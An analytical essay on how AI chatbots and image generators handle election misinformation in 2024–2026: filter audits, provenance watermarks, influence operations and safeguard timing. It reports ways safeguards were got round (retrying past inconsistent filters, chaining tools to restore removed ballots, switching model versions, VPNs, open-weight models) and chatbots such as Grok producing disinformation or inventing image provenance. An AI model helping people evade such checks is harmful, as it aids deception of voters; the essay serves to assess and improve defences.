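Many chatbots always show a reminder that they can make mistakes. Because it appears beside every answer, it can't help users tell which ones are wrong. A user who takes the reminder seriously has to check every answer or trust them all a little less, including those that correct false claims.

The closest experiments give little reason to expect much from a chatbot's general caution. The credibility labels for news sources that Aslett and colleagues tested didn't reduce false beliefs. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, found that marking an account as state media didn't change how accurate its tweets seemed. Both kinds of label describe a source rather than the specific claim a reader sees. In the third experiment by Carey and colleagues, a general warning made the facts that followed it less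 convincing. A chatbot's caution is about its own reliability rather than other people's lies, so the effect might differ, but it could also make accurate information less convincing.

A caution that appears only when there is reason to doubt the answer would be more informative than one on every answer. Suppose 33 of 100 answers contain an error, and the chatbot puts a caution on 40 answers, including 25 of the wrong ones. Users could find 25 of the 33 errors by checking only those 40 answers. The other 60 answers would contain eight errors, a rate of about 13%.

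But those eight errors might become more believable, because users could treat a missing caution as a guarantee. This would bring back the implied truth effect, so selective cautions are worth using only if the model can reliably identify its own weak answers. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models often gave definite answers about rules that had recently changed or depended on the voter's circumstances, so models need to get better at this. A caution that gives the reason for the doubt, such as "I couldn't find a statement from the county about this", is safer than a symbol or a stock phrase because the user can see what is missing.

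### Which form carries over best

Of the methods platforms use to correct false claims, explanation carries over best to chatbots, which can include it in their answers. A label on a post has to be short and compete with the post for attention, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour has chosen to read the reply. The chatbot can also address the exact version of the claim the user heard. In NPR's propaganda test, for example, Gemini rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a monastery and explained that it came from a Russian campaign to deflect blame.

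The main disadvantage is that some people may discount a correction because it comes from an AI. The chatbot can cite sources they are more likely to trust, following the credible-source approach that Carey and colleagues tested. For a Republican who doubts the 2020 result, it could cite Republican election officials who certified Biden's victory, or Trump-appointed judges who rejected fraud claims. Choosing and verifying two or three such facts would be wiser than listing ten, because each extra detail is another chance to make the kind of mistake that the Brennan Center found.

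New rumours will be harder to correct while reliable sources are scarce. Norden expects most of them to repeat old themes, such as ballots that suddenly appear after the polls close. A chatbot can explain straight away why late-counted ballots are normal and how officials keep track of them. This doesn't establish whether a particular batch was legitimate, so the chatbot should give the general explanation and add that nobody has yet confirmed the facts of the specific case.

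## Limiting and marking AI-made images and campaign material

Some companies whose chatbots reject stories about stuffed ballot boxes also offer image tools that will make a picture of one. A developer can block the request, alter the output, mark it as AI-made, or find and ban accounts that misuse the tool. Social media platforms have long experience with all of these except altering, because posts reach them already finished.

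### Blocking requests

Facebook's first rule on deepfakes, from January 2020, covered videos in which AI made people appear to say words they had never said. It did not cover the best-known misleading video of 2019, which made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, sound drunk, because the footage had been slowed down without AI. In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called the rule incoherent, and Meta switched to labelling most AI-made content instead of removing it.

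Many early rules for image generators had a different gap, because they depended on who was in the picture. ChatGPT's 2024 rules barred images of political figures, according to Michigan Public (2024). In the month before that year's election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of people on the two main presidential tickets. Like Facebook's count of labelled posts, this figure doesn't show how many requests got through.

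In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four popular AI image tools made election disinformation in 41% of tests. One of them, Midjourney, then pledged to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The Center's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reported that Midjourney still made misleading images of them in half the tests.

Those tests were each run at a single point in time. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) checked whether image generators applied their rules consistently. The researchers turned 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 image requests, and sent the same requests to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI every week for 18 weeks.

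OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. These percentages don't measure how well the filters worked, because many of the headlines described ordinary events such as campaign rallies, which a good filter should allow. The filters were also inconsistent, which is harder to excuse. Across all three services, only three of the requests were blocked in every week. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, then blocked about 64% of the requests, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets.

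An inconsistent filter offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If it stops each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − pⁿ

If a filter stops 90% of attempts, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting an image. The chance falls to about 10% if the filter stops 99%. These figures are only a rough guide because real filters stop some requests every time, but a block rate that sounds high may still not be enough. Platforms have the same problem. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, says people can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past moderation.

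### The Brennan Center's image tests

The Brennan Center study in which chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory also tested whether AI tools would make fake evidence for those theories. Ahmed reports that every tool tested between February and August 2026 made convincing fakes. The fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

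Larry Norden told Hendrix that the tools often added convincing details the researchers hadn't requested, such as government seals and real officials. The text in the images now looked right, though a couple of years earlier it might have revealed a fake.

The researchers also asked chatbots to help mass-produce such material. Most declined at that point because they classified it as disinformation. Grok complied, and in some tests its responses included a note that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Like Facebook's 2020 rule, Grok's list omitted a harm it should have covered.

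In October the researchers repeated the image tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) gives more details about the other companies.

| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Consistently made cartoons in response to election fraud prompts |
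| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| Three other generators | Made fake election material | Changed little |

The published results show what the tools can make, but not how often they make it. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* points out that image generators' output is largely random, so auditors need a very large sample. The change at Meta AI concerns a single request and could be due to chance. The change at OpenAI is more certain because the company announced it as a policy.

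People do post the kind of image the researchers tested. In June 2026, PolitiFact debunked a fake picture of someone stuffing a ballot box in California, which had appeared on X, TikTok, Facebook and Threads. A filter that looks for politicians' names would not stop such an image, because it doesn't have to show a politician.

### Partial substitutions and cartoons

A tool can make something close to what the user asked for instead of refusing. In 2024 OpenAI's image generator rewrote requests before carrying them out. Every request in Greene and colleagues' audit named a politician, but only 1% still did after rewriting. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for an unnamed male politician. This protects real people from false pictures of themselves, but it doesn't prevent scenes of fraud that involve nobody famous.

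Some substitutions are much weaker safeguards. When the Brennan Center asked Runway, a video and image tool, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway produced the scene with ordinary mail in place of the ballots. Another company's tool then put the ballots back. Runway had already made a realistic scene and left out only a detail that was easy to restore. The second tool may also have been less likely to refuse, because a request to change one object seems milder than a request for the whole scene.

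Uneven rules across versions of a product cause a similar problem. In the spring, ChatGPT's slower, more deliberate version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional. It refused to remove the mark, but the faster version removed it. Strict rules in one version therefore achieved very little while the other was available. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused altogether.

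Cartoons are a better substitute because they change the whole image. Someone who wanted to pass a cartoon off as evidence would need another tool to make the realistic scene, so the cartoon helps them much less than Runway's picture did. Cartoons also reduce the harm from false positives, since a teacher who wants a picture for a lesson on the history of ballot fraud gets a usable illustration instead of a refusal. This matters because most flags for rare types of request can be wrong.

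OpenAI applies the policy to images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. A fabricated scene of a candidate insulting voters might not count as either, so other rules would have to stop it. A cartoon can show a false voting date as clearly as a photograph can. OpenAI says its bans on election interference still apply to cartoons, so it still has to recognise the false date.

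### The 2024 AI Elections Accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to develop provenance tools, assess the risks of their models, look for deceptive content on their services and be open about their policies. The accord covered fake images, audio and video of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote. It would mostly not cover a fake image of an unnamed person stuffing a ballot box.

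The accord's signatories acted very differently. OpenAI blocked some requests and removed names from most of the rest, while Stability AI allowed almost every request in the audit until two weeks before the US election. Both could say they had acted before the vote, because the accord set no minimum standard and no deadline. AlgorithmWatch concluded from its own tests in 2024 that companies' efforts to stop deceptive images fell "far short of what is needed".

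Deepfakes nevertheless did less damage in 2024 than many had feared. The Munich Security Conference lists company self-regulation among several reasons, though it has some stake in that conclusion because it hosted the signing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) reached a similar view from interviews with campaign professionals, who are better placed to know what campaigns tried to do.

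Neither can show what would have happened without the accord. The Atlantic Council (2024) observed that people treated most deepfakes more like memes than credible evidence. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, AI did not drive two of the biggest false narratives in the weeks before the US vote, including the one about immigrants eating pets. Blocking more images would not have stopped those narratives.

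The pledge to be open about policies has held up worst. In August 2026, Norden could no longer find the accord's website and knew of no recent progress reports from the companies. CDT warned that the norms of 2024 were already breaking down while the tools for faking images and voices improved. Provenance marking, which several signatories have continued to develop, may be the accord's most durable result.

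### Metadata and watermarks

The C2PA standard uses one kind of provenance mark for images, signed metadata, which is a record stored in the image file. When an AI tool makes an image, it notes in the record that AI produced the image and adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image that would be different if anyone altered it. The tool then signs the record with a secret key. Software with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and whether the image has changed since.

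A watermark such as SynthID is a faint pattern in the image itself. People can't see it, but a detector designed for that pattern can find it.

| | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it can tell a viewer | Which tool made the image, and often when and how | That a particular company's tool made it |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| After someone edits the image | The signature no longer matches, unless the editing tool adds a new record | May survive, depending on the edit |
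| What a missing mark shows | Very little | Very little |

Metadata is easy to lose by accident, because taking a screenshot creates a new file and many services strip metadata from uploads. A watermark can survive when the metadata is gone, so it makes sense to use both. But an image with neither isn't necessarily a real photograph, because it may come from a tool that adds neither.

Voters see neither mark in a feed unless the platform checks for it and displays a label. Gemini's switch from a visible watermark to an invisible one therefore made viewers more dependent on platforms. Meta says it uses C2PA and other industry signals to label AI-made material. OpenAI has offered to work with platforms that want to use the marks when deciding which posts to recommend.

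Nobody outside the platforms can say how often this works. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed six of them, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and found that they disclosed little about how their AI features work or how they test them. A simple calculation shows how quickly small losses add up. If tools mark 90% of AI images, 70% of those marks survive posting, and platforms find and display half of the surviving ones, viewers see a label on

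0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 32%

of AI images. These numbers are invented, but a developer that reports only the first one would make the system look far better than it is.

### What California's law changed

Marking AI-made images was mostly voluntary until the California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The law requires companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer the public free tools for detecting those images.

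The law does not require one company's detector to read another company's marks. OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID technology, but its public checker checks only for watermarks from OpenAI's own tools. Someone who doesn't know where a suspicious picture of a ballot box came from may have to try several checkers. Norden wants a common standard, or tools that can read every company's marks.

Many people will ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-made. Before the law took effect, the Brennan Center found that most chatbots couldn't recognise AI-made images, including some they had made themselves. They sometimes invented a story about the event or credited the picture to a real photographer. Such answers are worse than having no detector, because they give people a reason to believe a fake image is real.

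*Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that most chatbots weren't checking for the new labels. Norden said that Gemini was the only chatbot his team tested after 2 August that read the metadata, which made it better at identifying AI images. Gemini also explained what the metadata did and didn't show, and told users to look for other evidence. Other developers could copy both practices without solving the much harder problem of recognising AI images from their appearance alone.

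### How AI labels affect belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-made image that had circulated online. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

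All the labels reduced belief. In the first experiment, labels saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labels saying that someone had manipulated or fabricated it lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

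The difference in wording matters because a provenance mark can support only the weaker label, "AI-generated". The mark shows how an image was made, so a platform can add that label automatically. Somebody has to judge the image's content before the platform can label it misleading. Meta gave up much of its capacity for such judgements in the US when it ended its fact-checking programme there.

The choice of label may matter less for some subjects than for others. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* describes an experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands that compared AI labels, fact-checkers' labels and community notes on false images. Overall, the three did not differ significantly in effectiveness, but community notes worked best for images about immigration, especially among participants with strong anti-migrant views.

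An AI label can also make people doubt something true. Wittenberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not they were true. Readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. An election office that labelled an AI-made picture in a correct guide to voting by mail could lose some readers' trust. The effect might be smaller for pictures than for headlines, but Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't test this because all their images were misleading.

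Their experiments also could not show how labels affect people's trust in unlabelled images, since each person saw only one post. The implied truth effect suggests that people may take a missing AI label as a sign that a picture is real. This would be a mistake, because people who want to deceive voters have the most reason to avoid marks. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 images, including 100 made by AI, and ten of those 100 are deceptive. The platform labels 50 of the AI-made images, including only one of the deceptive ones. The share of deceptive images among those without a label is then 9 out of 950, or 0.95%, compared with 1% before, so viewers would have little reason to trust unlabelled images more than they used to.

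A platform should therefore explain that a missing label means only that the platform found no mark. It could save prominent warnings for images that someone has found misleading, and note AI involvement less conspicuously for people who want to check.

### Covert campaigns and account bans

Blocking and marking deal with one image at a time, so they don't detect the pattern that an organised campaign leaves. Platforms look for groups of accounts that post the same material or hide who runs them. AI developers see an earlier stage of the work, including drafts, translations and sometimes paperwork. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. These updates helped to reveal campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

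OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian case "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026) describes both in full in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, supposedly devoted to the region's relations with India. It recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and produced most of the centre's research themselves. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

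The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. They were the first it had reported as high-impact, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. Both reached much of their audience through people outside the operation, such as editors and local researchers. OpenAI said they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A ban takes away a useful writing assistant but leaves the research centre and its staff in place.

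Bans can also come late. The earliest article by one of the invented journalists appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month of OpenAI's report. OpenAI already barred access from Russia, but both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

Even so, publishing the findings may do more good than the bans. An editor who learns that a contributor doesn't exist can reject the next article, whichever AI tool helped to write it. OpenAI chose not to name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, which limits the value of its report because the outlets' readers can't tell which articles to distrust.

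### Anthropic's influence-operation tests

A developer can also test how much help its model would give such a campaign. In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of two kinds of test. The first used 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Including legitimate requests is good practice, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

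The second test simulated longer conversations in which someone built an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. The lower scores are unsurprising because each step can look harmless by itself. An operation needs many conversations, so a failure rate of 6% to 10% would give a patient operator some useful material. Anthropic says it also monitors the released models, which could catch some of these failures, but the published scores don't measure the effect of that monitoring.

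Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and they would still have needed a lot of human direction. The test without safeguards is the better guide to what someone could do with an equally capable model that nobody supervises.

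### Where blocked users can go

People banned by one company can move to another. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, lists renewed activity by STORM-2035, an influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted before. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the people behind another operation it had disrupted were also linked to one that Anthropic later caught. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published its findings. The people behind other banned accounts had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and had asked it about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

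Displacement is much harder to detect when people move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see these users' requests or close their accounts, and the users can leave out the watermark. In Greene and colleagues' audit, StarryAI ran a modified open model and blocked none of the 7,200 requests it received. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filter, so this was StarryAI's choice, but people who run the model at home won't add one.

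Nobody has measured how many people go on to make an image elsewhere after ChatGPT or Gemini blocks it, and we can't infer this from how Trump's blocked tweets spread on other platforms.

The case for blocking is strongest for casual users. Ordinary users wrote most of the widely shared false posts on Facebook in 2020, and many people who would make a fake ballot picture on impulse won't install new software to do it. But one person with an open model can make a picture that thousands of others share. So blocking will probably reduce the number of fakes more than it reduces the reach of the most successful one. Platforms will still have to deal with that one.

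Legal penalties can apply whichever tool someone uses. A fake robocall in Biden's voice in January 2024 took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact, and the consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine. Nobody repeated it on that scale during the campaign, perhaps partly because of the fine, but a fine like that can't deter someone in Moscow or Tehran.

### AI in campaign ads

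Much of the AI-made political material of 2026 came from campaigns and their allies, who did not need to hide. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 ads made with AI, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project considers the new total almost certainly too low because AI is difficult to detect.

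The increase is too large to come only from better counting, but it doesn't measure deception. The $137 million is the value of ads that used AI in any way, whether for a harmless background or a fabricated speech. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes some of the harsher examples. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that celebrated the 9/11 attacks. Another showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Many viewers would probably recognise the second as an attack on the candidate's loyalties rather than a real event. A realistic fake of a candidate speaking, like the one of James Talarico in Texas, is harder to recognise.

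Official accounts have used the same methods. In January, a White House account posted an altered photograph of a protester in Minnesota that darkened her skin and showed her crying, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messaging also covers images and video. The ads show that such bans did not keep AI out of the campaign, though the published figures don't include which tools the advertisers used. A campaign with a large budget can hire a firm that uses another model. If it asks openly for what it wants, a ban may mainly affect small campaigns that rely on ChatGPT because they can't afford a production company.

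Requiring disclosure is more promising for these ads, because campaigns have to identify themselves to buy airtime or space on a platform. The seller can ask whether an ad contains realistic AI-made scenes and show the answer on screen. Facebook's experience suggests that disclosure works better when an honest answer doesn't stop the ad from running. During its ban on political ads after the 2020 election, many pages that had always declared their political ads stopped declaring them.

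## When measures start and stop, and political pressure on them

AI developers have to decide when to run their election safeguards and whether to keep them when politicians object. Social media platforms have sometimes handled both decisions badly. Facebook withdrew emergency measures while Donald Trump was still disputing the 2020 result, and YouTube and Meta later dropped rules they had once defended.

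### Facebook from October 2020 to January 2021

Facebook started its measures late in the 2020 US election campaign. Avaaz's *Facebook* (2021), a report by a campaign group that had been pressing the company to act, tracked popular pages that repeatedly shared misinformation. Their monthly interactions almost tripled, from 97 million in October 2019 to 277.9 million in October 2020. They began to fall only around 10 October, three weeks after in-person voting had opened in Minnesota and Virginia.

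Avaaz estimates that by acting earlier, Facebook could have prevented 10.1 billion views of content from pages that shared misinformation in the eight months before the election. Facebook's late start is clear without this figure, which overstates views of misinformation because it counts everything the pages posted, including the harmless posts that helped them build a following.

The measures then ended in stages. In early December Facebook broke up its civic integrity team and moved the staff elsewhere in the company. In mid-December it confirmed to the New York Times that it had stopped giving extra weight to trusted news publishers. The Electoral College had voted on 14 December, which may have looked like the end of the contest. But on 19 December Trump called his supporters to Washington, and on 6 January a crowd attacked the Capitol while Congress was meeting to count the electoral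 votes. That day Facebook turned some measures back on.

Withdrawing the measures may have helped cause the attack. Views of false posts rose in December, and Avaaz calls Facebook "a significant catalyst". Avaaz also found 267 pages and groups, with a combined following of 32 million, that spread content glorifying violence. It cites a study in which 55% of the people charged over the attack had no connection to extremist groups but had taken up extremist narratives and conspiracy theories.

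None of this establishes the cause. The combined following counts a person once for each page they followed, and the study of those charged doesn't show where they came across the narratives. The first "Stop the Steal" group gained hundreds of thousands of members in the days just after the vote, when the emergency measures were still running. Trump could also reach his supporters through television, rallies and Twitter. Facebook could have learned much more by withdrawing the measures state by state in random order and comparing what people saw.

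It is easier to show that the timetable was wrong than to show what effect the error had. Facebook introduced the measures to limit false claims about the election, and those claims mattered until Congress had counted the votes.

### Permanent or seasonal?

Facebook had reasons not to make its emergency measures permanent. A change to a feed affects everyone who opens it, including people who only want to see family photos. A chatbot's election safeguards mostly take effect only when a user asks about an election. A voting link, for example, appears when someone asks how to register, so leaving it on between elections has almost no downside. The platforms' best argument for ending measures after an election is therefore much weaker for a chatbot.

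Anthropic's figures show how sharply demand for election information changes. During one week before mid-October, 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, compared with about 10% on Election Day. Election questions had become about ten times as common, while other political conversations stayed at around 5%. A developer needs more staff and more frequent data checks for a peak like that, but not different rules.

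Anthropic describes its classifiers and investigators as "always-on", but it launches its banners for particular elections. The classifiers should run all year because influence operations also happen between elections. Seasonal banners are harder to justify, because Americans hold local and special elections throughout the year, and someone voting for a school board in April may have more trouble finding a polling place than someone voting for president. Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election information hub in November 2024, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026, during the primaries.

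Stricter measures are better suited to election season than to year-round use. When deceptive requests are rare, a larger share of the requests a filter catches are innocent. A rule that turns pictures of ballot boxes into cartoons will therefore annoy more innocent users for each deceptive one in a year without a major election. Other measures clearly belong to a particular time, such as declining to name the winner of a race that hasn't been called.

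How a developer builds a safeguard also limits when it can run. A developer can add or remove a banner, a filter or a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation) within hours. Anything a model learned in training stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Developers should therefore put temporary rules in the filter or the prompt, and use training for behaviour they want all year.

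### When to start and when to stop

Voting takes weeks, and some of the most important dates come before it begins. Federal law lets states close voter registration as early as 30 days before a federal election, which in 2026 meant the start of October.

| Date in 2026 | The election | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| March to September | Primaries | Anthropic published its plans in April and OpenAI in May; Google and Microsoft waited until September |
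| Early October | First registration deadlines | Claude's voting banner was already in place |
| 19–20 October | Early voting began in Texas; a fake video of a Senate candidate appeared the next day | OpenAI announced that official voting data and its cartoon rule were live |
| 28 October | Early voting continued | News outlets reported on OpenAI's election "war room" |
| 3 November | Election Day | ChatGPT had live vote counts after polls closed |
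| After 3 November | Counting and certification | OpenAI planned to keep the war room open until officials had counted every vote |

OpenAI may have switched on its voting data before announcing it on 20 October. If it didn't, the data arrived too late for voters whose registration deadline had passed two weeks earlier.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how quickly a problem can develop once voting has begun. A 20 October video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, NewsGuard found that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim. Google's summary cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

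Google and Microsoft had both announced their safeguards more than a month earlier, so starting on time wasn't enough. The chatbots had to answer questions about a new claim before reliable outlets had covered it, and a Texan could have asked in the morning and voted that afternoon. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, wants chatbots to tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced. That would help in the first hours, but developers also need people on duty who can stop a chatbot from repeating a particular claim.

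OpenAI's war room, officially called the Election Operations Center, had roughly that job. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that it brought teams together to respond to new problems and enforce the company's policies. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) adds that it aimed to prevent OpenAI's models from acting in a rogue way. Facebook had opened an election war room in 2018, and *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) calls the idea "an old playbook". The idea is sensible if the team starts before voting does. News of OpenAI's war room came nine days after early voting began in Texas.

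The planned end date is also a weakness. Recounts, lawsuits and certification can continue after officials have counted every vote, and false claims rebounded on Facebook during that stage in 2020.

The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines for very large platforms and search engines recommend a longer period, with measures in place one to six months before an election period and kept for at least a month after the vote. If Facebook had followed that one-month minimum in the US in 2020, it could have stopped on 3 December, over a month before Congress counted the electoral votes. Because dates that work in one country can fail in another, it is safer to tie the start of measures to the first registration deadline or the first ballots sent out, and the end to final certification, including the count in Congress after a presidential election.

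Election officials also need to know whom to contact outside election season. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers just before the midterms, where speakers called for better coordination between election offices, AI companies and civil society. A war room that opens in late October can help with this coordination for only a few weeks, and by then officials have little time to build new relationships.

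### What monitors saw after the 2026 vote

The period after the midterms was calmer than the one after the 2020 election. *After the Vote*, a review of social media by Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful online content, still found plenty of fraud rumours. On Election Day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty machines and speculated that someone had planned the problems to stop Republicans from voting. That night, many of the same accounts called the results statistically implausible.

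The rumours faded after Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later posted doubts about the voting machines, but these did not spread widely. Open Measures saw no disruptive protests or other offline mobilisation.

The timing suggests that Trump's statement mattered, though the size of the Democrats' victory may also have made the fraud claims less appealing. Open Measures monitored social media rather than chatbots, so its findings don't show whether AI safeguards helped. Anthropic reported that misuse of Claude for the election "remained rare", but a company can count only the misuse it detects.

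The calm is therefore not a good reason to relax the safeguards, because they were not tested in the situation where they would be most needed, when a losing president spends two months insisting that he won.

### Reversals at YouTube and Meta

In December 2020, once enough states had certified their results to determine the winner, YouTube began removing videos that falsely blamed fraud for the outcome of the presidential election. It removed tens of thousands before it stopped in June 2023, saying that removal curbed some misinformation but could also restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It kept its rules against false information about when, where and how to vote. In September 2025, its parent company told a congressional committee that people banned under the expired rules could apply to return.

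YouTube's argument has some merit, because by 2023 the election had been over for more than two years and removing claims about it could no longer affect its outcome. But Trump was running again, and the same claims could make people doubt the next result. YouTube published no evidence that would let outsiders weigh the two risks.

Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, about two weeks before Trump returned to office, and closed it that April. Mark Zuckerberg described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Bernard recalls that Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with jail over a politically neutral donation that Zuckerberg and his wife made to support election offices in 2020. Nobody outside Meta can say whether the company changed its mind about fact-checking or responded to the threat, and it may have done both.

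Politicians have also pushed companies to remove more. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The majority said they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own decisions, had caused the restrictions they complained of or would probably cause more. It noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials. The dissenting justices thought at least one of the users had shown enough to have standing.

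The Court didn't decide whether the government did anything wrong, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that the government did not. It also left open how far officials may go in urging a company to remove lawful speech.

### When a neutral rule affects one side more

Conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more often, and they are right about the frequency. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump or pro-Biden hashtag in October 2020. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of about 4.4.

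The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Professional fact-checkers might have rated the sites unfairly, so the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans alone. The difference remained. They found a similar pattern in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

We can split the suspension ratio into two parts:

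suspension ratio = (ratio of rule-breaking) × (ratio of suspensions for the same rule-breaking)

If Trump supporters broke the rules 4.4 times as often, Twitter could have treated everyone identically and still produced this result. If they broke them three times as often, a factor of about 1.5 would need another explanation. Bias could explain it, but so could more serious violations or a larger share of bots among their accounts, which the study found some sign of.

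Mosleh and colleagues show that a fair rule would probably have had uneven results, but not that Twitter's enforcement was fair. They couldn't see why Twitter had suspended each account, and many suspensions may have had nothing to do with news links. Their data also can't settle which behaviour a company should punish, and a rule against misinformation will affect the parties differently from a rule against insults.

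The same thing will happen to chatbots. If most people who ask whether the 2020 election was stolen are Republicans, a chatbot that answers accurately will contradict Republicans more often. A developer can check for bias by testing whether the chatbot is just as firm in correcting equally false claims that appeal to Democrats.

### Pressure on AI developers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). The order calls for models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI.

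The order covers only what the government buys, but developers usually build their public and government products on the same models, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust both. The order's requirements of truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict on election questions. Telling a user that fraud didn't decide the 2020 election is truthful, but an official who believes otherwise may not consider it neutral.

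Four months later, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. The company had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before the order, and Fortune had to correct its story on this point. The order, and accusations of liberal bias from the White House's AI adviser, may better explain why Anthropic published the test than why it trained Claude to be even-handed.

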